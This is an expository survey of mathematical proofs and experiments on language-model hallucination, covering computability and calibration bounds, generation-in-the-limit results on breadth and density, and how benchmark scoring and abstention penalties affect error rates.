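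Xu and colleagues identify some natural problems that models must fail by comparing how long a problem takes to solve with how long a model can run. Existing models run in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2ⁿ steps, so a model must fail once n is large enough. For n = 20, the list has 1,048,576 strings.

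Another example is deciding whether some of the numbers in a set add up to a given target. This example depends on P ≠ NP, an unproved conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly. These limits on computing are real, but an incomplete list is not a plausible falsehood, and a model can avoid error by reporting that a problem is too large for it.

Self-checking doesn't avoid the theorem. A model that criticizes its own drafts is still a computable function, and so is a group of models that vote, so the same construction produces an f on which they hallucinate. Xu and colleagues exempt systems that consult outside databases, because these receive information about f beyond the training examples. Having a tool isn't enough for the exemption, because a model with a calculator attached, for example, is still a computable function and would hallucinate on some f. A database helps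 when it already contains correct answers for the f in question.

### Infinitely many errors with a small probability

The diagonal argument shows that errors exist, but not how often a user would meet one. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a stronger version of the theorem. They allow each input a set of acceptable outputs instead of just one. For some choice of these sets, every computable model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs.

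The sets of acceptable outputs are never empty, even for questions without a yes-or-no answer. For example, if the question is whether the continuum hypothesis is true, an acceptable output is that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove it.

Suzuki and colleagues then ask how probable a hallucination is when inputs arrive at random. An infinite set of inputs can have a very small total probability. They illustrate this with probabilities that halve at each step. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and question i with probability (1/2)ⁱ. A model that is wrong about every question after the 20th is wrong about infinitely many questions, but the chance that a user asks one of them is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

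Their main theorem is that some training method, given enough good data, will very probably bring the chance of hallucination below any chosen level, whatever the acceptable outputs are. They prove it by describing such a method, the Rote Memorizer, which stores every question and answer in its training data. If a new question matches a stored one, it returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns an empty string. There are only finitely many short questions, so with enough data it will have stored almost all the ones users are likely to ask. Very long questions are rare enough to ignore.

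With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, their formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples to cover questions of up to 20 characters. One of their own sample inputs, "What is language?", has 17. They don't propose building this system or claim that real models need so much data. A better method could use the patterns in real language, but they assume no patterns because the diagonal argument doesn't assume any either.

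The theorem also assumes that training questions come from the same distribution as users' later questions, which Bowen Xu denies in the open-world argument. And the training answers must be acceptable, although Suzuki and colleagues say it would essentially be enough for the most frequent answer to each question to be acceptable.

They compare the result with data compression, where engineers ignore a huge number of possible messages because these almost never occur. They accept that how many rare errors are tolerable depends on the application. An error rate that is negligible for film recommendations might be far too high for drug doses.

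Their reply shows that a model can hallucinate on infinitely many inputs without hallucinating often. But it gives no reason to expect a low error rate from any existing model, since nobody has 10³⁰ checked examples. They conclude that the diagonal argument can't explain why a model hallucinates often enough to matter, and that the cause lies in its data or its algorithm, including limits on computing time.

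### From recognizing valid outputs to generating them

The second family of proofs starts from how models learn. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala give the example "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". People often post sentences like this, so a model that predicts text well should give them some probability. But if the model makes one up by combining a name, a dish and a restaurant that go together, the sentence will almost certainly be false.

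OpenAI's 2025 paper, by Kalai, Vempala and two co-authors, generalizes this result. Its theorem concerns a finite set of plausible outputs, divided into valid outputs, V, and errors, E, which include hallucinations. The error rate, err, is the probability that the model produces an output in E.

The theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors. This favors the model, since errors in the data would probably add to its own. It also means the result holds for definitions of hallucination that use the training data as the reference, because a false claim has no support in error-free data.

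Generating a valid output is, in a sense, at least as hard as recognizing one. The theorem makes this precise using an imaginary test of labeling statements as valid or not. Half the statements are valid, drawn with the same relative frequencies as in the model's training text. The other half are errors, all equally likely.

Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of the test that this rule gets wrong is err_iiv, short for "is it valid". The theorem is:

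err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid outputs divided by the number of errors. It is small for a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in its training text.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model mislabels 10% of the test, |V|/|E| is 1/364, and δ is 0.02. Its error rate is then at least 0.20 − 0.003 − 0.02, or about 0.18. If "I don't know" also counts as a valid answer, |V|/|E| becomes 2/364, which lowers this bound by less than 0.003.

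The proof divides the mistakes on the test into two kinds:

1. **False statements that the rule accepts.** The errors share half the test equally, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. If the rule accepts an error, the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as large. The model's errors above the threshold are therefore at least twice as frequent as this kind of mistake.
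2. **Valid statements that the rule rejects.** Valid statements make up half the test, so doubling this kind of mistake gives the share of real text that falls below the threshold. The model's own output falls below it equally often, give or take δ. Valid statements can account for only a little of that output, because there are |V| of them at most and each has a probability of no more than 1/|E|. Together they make up at most |V|/|E|, and everything else the model generates below the threshold is false.

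Adding the two parts gives the inequality, which is useful only when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones. A true-or-false question has one of each, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the right-hand side is never above zero.

### Why pretraining should keep δ small

The inequality holds for every model, including models that make no errors. A model that always outputs "I don't know" is never wrong. If this reply makes up 1% of the training text and the model gives it 100% of the time, δ is 0.99, which brings the right-hand side just below zero. The theorem therefore allows error-free models, but they must have a large δ whenever they would do badly on the test and wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones.

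OpenAI argues that minimizing the pretraining loss makes δ small. Suppose 80% of a model's output lies above the threshold, but only 70% of real text does, so δ is 0.10. Training could multiply the probabilities of all outputs above the threshold by a number slightly below one, then rescale all probabilities to sum to one. This would bring the model closer to real text and reduce the loss.

At the starting multiplier of 1, the loss changes with the multiplier at a rate of size δ. If adjusting the multiplier cannot reduce the loss, δ is zero. A large network should be able to approximate an adjustment this simple, so pretraining should leave δ close to zero.

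A small δ is still a weak condition, because a model that gave every plausible output the same probability would have a δ of zero and be wrong almost all the time. The evidence from real models is also indirect. OpenAI's paper reproduces charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, but the charts come from multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to choose a letter.

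### Facts that appear only once

The inequality gives a minimum error rate only if we know how badly a model must do on the test. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and Vempala worked this out using an estimate by Alan Turing that I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose the training data has 1,000 sentences that each give someone's birthday, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in the data. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next such sentence is about someone new is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The reasoning is to treat a random sentence from the 1,000 as the next one. It is about someone the other 999 don't mention only if it is one of the 200.

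A calibrated model has to allow for those new people. About 20% of the birthdays it is asked to supply will be missing from its training data, and a guess at one of them is wrong 364 times in 365. According to OpenAI's paper, a base model can therefore be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them appear exactly once in pretraining. A model that only repeated its training sentences would make no errors, but its δ would be about 0.20, because it would never produce the fifth of real text that is new.

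Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version that Nature published in April, give the bound with all its corrections:

err ≥ sr − 2/E_min − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. E_min is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The bound holds with at least 99% probability.

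The third term accounts for chance in which facts reach the training data, and it is large when N is small. If the singleton rate is 0.20 and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is about 0.19 for a billion examples and 0.08 for a million. For ten thousand examples the formula gives a negative number, which places no limit on how low the error rate can be.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves this by treating birthdays missing from the training data as if they were chosen at random after training ended. It can do so because training can't depend on dates the data doesn't contain. Whatever probabilities the model has learned, each of the 365 dates is then equally likely to be correct, so the model mislabels, on average, half of the part of the test that concerns missing birthdays. If that part makes up 20% of the test, err_iiv is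 about 0.10, and doubling it gives back the 20%.

The supplement also shows that the bound is close to the best possible. It describes a calibrated method that memorizes every answer in its data and guesses evenly when it has none. The method's error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate.

This method gets the singletons right, since it has memorized them. They only help estimate how many other facts never appear. The singleton rate is a share of training examples rather than of people. If the other 800 sentences in the example were all about 50 celebrities, then 200 of the 250 people, or 80%, would appear only once, but the estimate would still be 20%. The bound also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as they appear in the training data. Someone who asked only about the celebrities would see fewer errors.

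Kalai and Vempala's original proof was narrower. It did not cover prompts or "I don't know" answers, and it allowed at most one fact per document. It also assumed that, after training, every unseen statement was equally likely to be true. They acknowledge that this assumption fails for people with regular habits. If someone eats the same lunch in the same place every day, a model can learn the habit and hallucinate less. *Innovation* separates two conclusions of their work. The first is that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate if the probability of unseen facts exceeds a small error term. The second is that its hallucination rate is then roughly equal to that probability.

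The later version allows for "I don't know" in the training data, but adding more of these answers doesn't remove the problem. A calibrated model learns how often people decline a certain kind of question, which is different from learning when it lacks the answer itself. If people in the training text decline 30% of questions about birthdays, the model can decline 30% of the time when asked about someone who isn't in that text, and guess the other 70%.

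Kalai and colleagues report that a follow-up study by Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns largely supports the predicted link between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

### Miscounted letters and misread documents

The singleton bound doesn't explain every hallucination. Most countries' capitals appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But book and article titles also tend to appear repeatedly, on authors' web pages and in other works' reference lists, and models have often made up titles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the models themselves may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

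The general inequality still covers such errors, because it applies no matter why a model does badly on the test. OpenAI's paper illustrates this with trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and predict each word from the previous two. Its example prompts are "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both end in "out of", so a trigram model makes the same prediction for each, although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time.

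A separate theorem for questions with exactly one correct answer gives the same figure:

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

C is the smallest number of choices for any question, and opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the given type can achieve. Here C is 2 and opt is 1/2, so the error rate is at least 1/2.

DeepSeek-V3 failed in a similar way when it miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which is an intrinsic hallucination. Models receive the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K instead of as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D.

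So the inequality applies to miscounting, but the minimum it gives depends on the type of model, and a better model can lower it. A better model wouldn't help with a stranger's birthday that isn't in the training data. The diagonal argument doesn't explain the miscount, because counting letters is an easy computation. Xu and colleagues say their work doesn't account for errors on problems within a model's computational abilities.

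Kalai and Vempala also found no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a document it has been given. A checker can compare the output with the document and filter out contradictions. Their proof doesn't rule out a developer preventing all such errors, such as a summary that puts Collins on the Moon when the document says it was Aldrin. They found no such reason for errors in arithmetic or other facts that follow rules either.

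### Base models and assistants

The statistical bound is a problem for base models because pretraining pushes them toward a small δ. Developers can accept a larger δ in post-training. OpenAI's paper describes a system that answers questions from a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for problems such as 3 + 8, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, and the paper concludes that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". OpenAI says in its accompanying post that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and Vempala made a similar point in 2023, despite their paper's title.

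Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models should be poorly calibrated. By calibration they mean generating statements about as often as they occur in real text, so they are not recommending overconfidence. A model that always declines to guess a stranger's birthday is poorly calibrated in this sense, because real text often states the date. The model could still accurately estimate how likely its answers are to be right.

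The two families of proof classify the database system in opposite ways. It hallucinates on almost every input under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, because "I don't know" is hardly ever the one correct output, but it never hallucinates under OpenAI's. Neither definition measures how useful the system would be, which depends largely on how many questions it can answer. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) examines how much a system can answer with a guarantee of being right.

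## Proofs about the cost of avoiding hallucination

A program that answers "I don't know" to every question never hallucinates, but nobody would use it. Proofs that some hallucination is unavoidable therefore don't settle the practical question of how much a system has to give up to avoid it. Mathematicians have studied two such losses. A system that declines to answer loses coverage, and one that produces only safe statements may lose breadth, the range of valid things it can produce.

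### The dispute over "inevitable"

Several papers claim inevitability in their titles, including *Hallucination is Inevitable* and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. OpenAI lists this claim as a misconception in its 2025 post. Illinois Tech's library guide, *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, concludes that hallucinations are inevitable. Its references include OpenAI's own paper and a news article headlined "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable".

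These claims concern different systems. Xu and colleagues' theorem applies to a system that must give the one correct output for every input. Kalai and Vempala's applies to a calibrated base model, and Bowen Xu's argument applies to a system that keeps answering new kinds of question. OpenAI's claim is about a system that can decline to answer. The other three results don't rule out a system that avoids errors by declining as often as it needs to, and OpenAI expects that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions are unanswerable. The headline leaves out that OpenAI's paper limits its claim of inevitability to base models.

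OpenAI's database with a calculator attached makes no errors, but it would answer "I don't know" to almost everything people ask a chatbot.

### Coverage and inseparable sets

In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Takuma Imamura asks how large a set of questions an error-free system can cover. The questions have yes-or-no answers, and a hallucination is a wrong "Yes" or "No". The system can also abstain, but it must respond to every question in finite time.

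Alonzo Church and Alan Turing's work in 1936 established that no program can correctly answer every question of the form "Will this program ever stop?", so a system that never abstains must get some of these questions wrong. Imamura shows that allowing abstention doesn't fully solve the problem. No system can answer correctly whenever somebody could in principle find the answer and abstain on the rest. This is an immediate consequence of older theorems.

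A standard example explains why. Each computer program runs with its own code as input. Some programs print "Yes" and stop, some print "No" and stop, and the rest print something else or run forever. The task is to determine whether each program prints "No". Anyone can do this for the first two groups by running the program and waiting. So suppose we require a checker to answer correctly only for those two groups and let it abstain on the rest.

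No such checker can exist. If it did, a programmer could build a second program, D, around it. D runs the checker on whatever code it receives. It prints "Yes" if the checker answers "Yes", and it prints "No" if the checker answers "No" or abstains. Now give D its own code:

- If D prints "Yes", it belongs to the first group, so the checker must have answered "No" to the question "Does it print No?" But then D would have printed "No".
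- If D prints "No", it belongs to the second group, so the checker must have answered "Yes". But then D would have printed "Yes".

D always stops because the checker does, so there is no third possibility. Mathematicians call the two groups computably inseparable, which means that no program that always stops can separate all of one group from all of the other, however it sorts everything else.

Imamura applies this to mathematics. A consistent formal theory strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem can prove some sentences, refute others, and do neither for the rest. The sets of provable and refutable sentences are computably inseparable, so an error-free system that always responds must abstain on some sentences that the theory can prove or refute. It must abstain on infinitely many of them, because a lookup table could supply any finite number of missing answers.

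A program can find every one of these answers by going through all possible proofs in order until it reaches a proof or a refutation of the sentence. But if the sentence has neither, the program runs forever, and someone waiting for it can't tell whether a proof is about to turn up. To abstain, the program needs a rule for when to give up. A longer time limit increases coverage without adding errors, but no rule that a program can calculate will always wait long enough. A more powerful machine would still have limits of this kind. If it could solve Turing's halting problem, it could separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, but it couldn't separate certain other pairs of sets.

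These are worst cases, and Imamura notes that they give no estimate of how often a real system errs. The theorem does not apply to some parts of mathematics, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where an algorithm can settle every sentence. It also does not limit coverage of a finite list of facts, such as the Apollo launch sites. The result does show that, in general, a perfectly cautious system must decline some questions that have answers.

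### Safe output from an unknown target

People also ask chatbots for things that have many acceptable answers, such as a story or a list of examples. The chatbot can then avoid errors by keeping to safe ones.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study language generation as a game. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, standing for everything that is valid. Both players have a numbered list of candidate languages, which may be infinitely long. An adversary secretly chooses one of them as the target and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, but must eventually reveal every string. After each one, the generator must produce a string that the adversary has not yet revealed. Nobody tells it whether that string was valid. The generator succeeds if, after some finite time, all its strings belong to the target.

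Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every such list. This is surprising because the closely related task of naming the target is usually impossible. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that no algorithm can always name the target, even for quite simple families of languages, and Dana Angluin later worked out exactly which families allow it.

An example adapted from Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, shows how the two tasks differ. The target is either all integers or all integers from −n upward, for some n. So far, the lowest number revealed is −5. The candidates that still fit disagree about what the generator could say next:

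| Possible target | 7 | −6 | −7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 upward | Valid | Error | Error |
| −6 upward | Valid | Valid | Error |
| −7 upward | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| All integers | Valid | Valid | Valid |

The generator can output 7, then 8, and so on forever without an error. It never has to identify the correct target, and it may never be able to.

Finding the safe strings in general is difficult. The obvious method, using the first candidate that the examples haven't contradicted, can fail. Suppose the list begins with "all integers", followed by "0 upward", "−1 upward" and so on. No example can contradict "all integers", so the generator would never move past it. If the target was "−5 upward", it could go on producing invalid numbers like −1,000 forever.

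Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm tends to choose smaller candidates. At step t it considers the first t candidates and discards any that the examples contradict. A remaining candidate qualifies if it lies entirely inside every surviving candidate before it on the list, and the algorithm generates from the last one that qualifies. In the example, "−5 upward" qualifies because it lies inside "all integers", but "−6 upward" doesn't because it extends beyond "−5 upward". Since "−5 upward" is seventh on the list, the algorithm starts using it at step 7 if −5 is still the lowest number revealed. For any list, the target qualifies at every step from some point on, and any qualifying candidate further down the list lies inside it.

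This guarantee allows the generator to make any finite number of errors before it stops making them, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare those early errors to hallucination. With an infinite list, neither the generator nor its users can determine when the last error has passed. Their proof that some fixed number of examples is always enough to end the errors applies only to a finite list.

The theorem is also consistent with the statistical lower bound for base models, because that bound depends on calibration, and this generator does not have to match how often strings occur in real text.

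### The price of covering everything

Producing 7, 8, 9 and so on is safe, but it leaves out every number below −5. A generator that must cover the whole target, whichever it is, has to output −6 at some point, which is a hallucination if the target is "−5 upward".

Waiting for more examples doesn't help. Charikar and Pabbaraju ask for what they call exhaustive generation. From some point on, it should be possible to stop the examples at any step and let the generator run by itself. Its further output should contain only finitely many errors and, together with everything that either player has already produced, should cover the target. An adversary can prevent this as follows:

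1. It reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on, as if the target were "0 upward". Since that might be true, a successful generator must reach a point where the output it would go on to produce includes only finitely many negative numbers.
2. The adversary then reveals −1 and carries on as if the target were "−1 upward", until the generator's future output includes only finitely many numbers below −1.
3. It does the same with −2, −3 and every other negative number.

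Every integer eventually appears, so the target was "all integers" throughout. But at every stage there was a moment when the generator, if it had seen no more numbers, would have missed almost all the integers below the lowest one revealed so far. It therefore never reaches a point after which it would always cover the target. Allowing the generator to make random choices doesn't help, even if it only has to succeed with a probability above one half at each step.

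Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, reached a similar conclusion for examples drawn at random rather than chosen by an adversary. They call a generator consistent if the chance that it can produce anything invalid or already in the training data goes to zero as the data grows. It has breadth if the chance that it can produce every valid string outside the data goes to one. Their extreme case of avoiding hallucination without breadth is a model that always outputs "I am a language model".

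They proved that, for every collection in which naming the target is impossible, no generator in a broad class can have both properties. The class includes anything that produces text one token at a time, even if it also calls other programs. The proof relies on the fact that a generator in this class with both properties would reveal the target. In the integer example, an observer could check whether the generator can produce −6, and so learn whether −6 is in the target. By checking enough numbers, the observer could identify the target, which Gold and Angluin had shown to be impossible.

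Allowing the generator to miss a finite number of valid strings doesn't help either, at least for generators that eventually settle on a fixed set of outputs.

Their use of "hallucination" is not quite consistent. A footnote excludes false statements copied from the training data and miscalculations such as "1+1 = 3". But in the mathematics, every string outside the target is a hallucination, including "1+1 = 3" if the target contains only true statements.

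How many errors a generator must make to cover the whole target depends on the candidates. In another of Charikar and Pabbaraju's cases, the target is either all integers or all integers except one. A generator can ignore the examples it is shown and produce 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on. It covers every possible target and makes at most one error. This satisfies their definition but not the stricter one of Kalavasis and colleagues, who require that the generator's possible outputs eventually match the target exactly.

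The most practical result in this group concerns negative examples, which are strings marked as invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues show that with these, a generator can have both consistency and breadth for any countable collection, meaning any whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the integer example, the generator can assume that the target is "all integers" until it receives a number marked invalid. If that number is −9, and −5 is known to be valid, only four targets remain, and labels for −6, −7 and −8 will identify the correct one.

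Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that post-training feedback, which can supply such negative examples, may be crucial for reducing hallucination without losing variety. This is a plausible reading of the theorem, but the theorem doesn't show how much real feedback achieves, because graders label only a tiny share of possible outputs and sometimes label them wrongly.

### How much variety a safe generator can keep

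The impossibility results treat breadth as all or nothing, so a generator that misses one string in a million fails just as one that repeats itself does. OpenAI's paper summarizes them as a choice between invalid outputs and "mode collapse", in which output shrinks to a small part of the possible range. That summary is fair if missing anything at all counts as collapse, but later work found that the loss of breadth can be much smaller than the term suggests.

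Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm can collapse. Suppose the first candidate, which is also the target, is all positive integers. Each later candidate consists of the powers of ten and the numbers from 1 to j, for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The adversary reveals 1, 10, 2, 100, 3, 1,000 and so on. The algorithm's first output is 2. After that, it always chooses the smallest candidate that fits. The adversary has already revealed every number from 1 to j in that candidate, so the algorithm produces only powers of ten. Its output is all valid, but only seven of the first million positive integers are powers of ten, and their share keeps falling toward zero.

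Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measure this loss. They put all strings in a fixed order and ask what share of the first N strings in the target the generator ever produces, as N grows without limit. The lower density is the lowest level to which that share keeps returning:

lower density = lim inf, as N → ∞, of (number of the target's first N strings that the generator produces) ÷ N

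Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that eventually stops making errors and whose output always has a lower density of at least 1/8 in the target language. No algorithm can guarantee more than 1/2, because the adversary can keep revealing the first string that neither player has used, and so take half of the target language before the generator gets to it. Kleinberg and Wei reached 1/2 in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025).

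The ceiling of 1/2 comes from taking turns, so it would apply even to a generator that knew the target from the start. By this measure, a generator that has to learn what is valid from examples can avoid errors in the long run and still guarantee as much variety as one that already knows.

This is compatible with the impossibility proofs because sparse omissions don't lower density. A generator that never produced a power of ten would lose no density. It could also leave ever longer gaps without losing density, provided they were rare enough. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) studies this problem using Banach density, which is measured over long stretches anywhere in the order, not just those that begin at the start.

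*Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter proof of the 1/2 result, which other researchers have formalized in the proof checker Lean. Its algorithm is a version of the original that waits longer before considering additional candidates. The current choice must first last for a long time, and that waiting time doubles at each stage. While it waits, the algorithm outputs the smallest unused numbers from its current choice. In the powers-of-ten example, it would spend long periods working through 1, 2, 3 and so on before narrowing its output. If the target is one of the narrow sets, it makes more errors while it waits, but the definition of success allows any finite number of errors.

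Making random choices raises the density an algorithm can guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the adversary has to fix its order in advance and can't react to the generator. No algorithm can do better. Cai and colleagues also show that a generator can keep the same guarantees under several orders at once, which matters because two users may disagree about which strings are important.

### What continued errors can buy

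In all these results, a string counts no matter how late the generator produces it. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) adds deadlines, so the string ranked i in the target counts only if the generator produces it by step D(i).

With deadlines, for some collections, any generator that is certain to eventually stop making errors has a guaranteed density of zero, however generous the deadlines are. The powers-of-ten collection is one example. The adversary begins as if the target were one of the narrow sets, and a generator that is certain to stop making errors must at some point keep to that set. The adversary then waits until the deadlines for a long run of ordinary numbers have passed before revealing that the target is larger, and it can repeat this indefinitely.

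Ganju and colleagues restore the density of 1/2 by letting the generator make infinitely many errors, as long as their share of its output falls to zero. This works if the deadlines grow faster than in proportion to rank, but not if they grow only in proportion to it. They also calculate that if string i is due by step i², the share of errors after t steps has to stay above roughly 1/√t. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 1% after 10,000 steps and 0.1% after a million.

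*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) allows errors to continue at a constant rate and drops the deadlines. For every rate above zero, it constructs a collection of languages that a generator can handle at that rate but not at any lower one. For other collections, no amount of hallucination raises the density, and the paper leaves open whether it does for any collection. These constructions need uncountable collections, whose languages can't all be put in a numbered list. Any collection whose languages all have finite descriptions is countable, and for countable collections a generator can reach a density of 1/2 with finitely many errors.

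They also point out that a generator can lower its basic hallucination rate, the share of steps at which it errs, by repeating valid strings. Suppose it produces equally many different valid and invalid strings, each valid one 99 times and each invalid one once. Its hallucination rate is then 1%, although half of the different strings are invalid. They therefore prove a second set of results for generators that can't repeat a string.

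### Breadth is not creativity

Breadth in these proofs is only the range of valid strings a generator can produce. Kleinberg and Wei connect it to a concern about creative work, that chatbots may be making writing styles narrow and uniform. Variety is part of what people mean by creativity, but breadth leaves out most other parts of creativity, so the proofs don't show that a model must hallucinate to be creative.

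Quality plays almost no part in these proofs. A dull sentence and a brilliant one count equally if both are valid. Density does depend on the order of the strings, and someone could put the best ones first, but that order is an input to the problem, so the generator doesn't have to identify which strings are good. Since density is a limit, a generator could also miss the best billion strings without changing its score.

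Novelty means only that the adversary hasn't revealed the string yet. Cai and colleagues give the example of a generator that meets this requirement by writing "this generator is good", then "this generator is very good", then "very very good", and so on.

Kalavasis and colleagues' definition of breadth also ignores how likely each output is. A standard language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so unless its operator cuts off the unlikely ones, it can in principle produce any text. This gives it complete breadth but also makes it fail consistency. Raising the temperature makes its output more varied but doesn't change the set of texts it could produce, so its breadth stays the same. Measuring creativity in real models requires experiments on what they usually produce.

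Finally, an invalid string earns no credit in the proofs, however interesting it is. Outputting −6 is worth the risk only because it might be valid. A novelist who keeps the sister the model invented for Ada, the lighthouse keeper, is in effect changing the target, which neither player in these games can do.

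## Experiments on making models abstain

The proofs about coverage describe systems that never make an error. Developers can reduce the errors that real models make by having them decline more questions. Experiments can measure how many false answers this prevents and how many correct ones it also prevents.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model loses no points by guessing. OpenAI's example is questions about unfamiliar birthdays, where a random date is right about once in 365 tries. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses can expect about 10 right answers and 3,640 wrong ones, and it will rank above a model that abstained on all of them. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever probabilities the model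 assigns to the possible answers.

They also examined ten evaluations used by four influential leaderboards, and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. In WildBench, language models grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help solve the user's problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with faults such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an invented answer.

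Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, also reports a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that gave only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, would have no calibration error.

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, does record abstentions. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Their ideal model gets as many questions right as possible and doesn't attempt those it isn't confident about. But developers often report only the share of correct answers, which conceals a large difference between two of OpenAI's smaller models:

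| Model | Instructions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without instructions, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When told in the prompt that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini guessed too, and its accuracy was slightly higher than o4-mini's.

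The last row also gives an idea of how many correct answers GPT-5-mini had missed by abstaining. When it answered almost everything, its share of correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong ones by 55.9, so fewer than one in ten of the answers it had been withholding would have been right.

### How a penalty sets a threshold

Some exams for people discourage guessing by taking marks off for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

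p − (1 − p) × L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when

p > L/(1 + L)

For a model that is 60% sure of its answer, the best choice depends on the penalty:

| Penalty L | Confidence needed | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

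The net score in AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1, so it rewards any guess that is more likely right than wrong.

A scorer can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, a model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 if it answers, so it should abstain. Kalai and colleagues use this version in their main experiment because they think it is easier to understand.

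No single penalty suits every question. They note that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up an elevator's capacity limit, and that overstating the capacity is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. They propose an "open rubric", in which the prompt includes the rules for scoring the answer. Evaluators have usually applied penalties only after the model has answered, when they can no longer affect its answer.

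A threshold also depends on the model's estimate of its own accuracy. A model that estimates an 80% chance of being right when the true chance is 60% will answer when the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer.

### Two answers and a consistency check

Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They combined the rubrics with a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

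With no rubric in the prompt, the check reduced the number of both wrong and correct answers. Readers can calculate the share of wrong answers from the published scores, because a score with a penalty of 1 is the share correct minus the share wrong.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct answers lost per 10 errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | About 5 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | About 2 |
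| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | About 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | About 3 |

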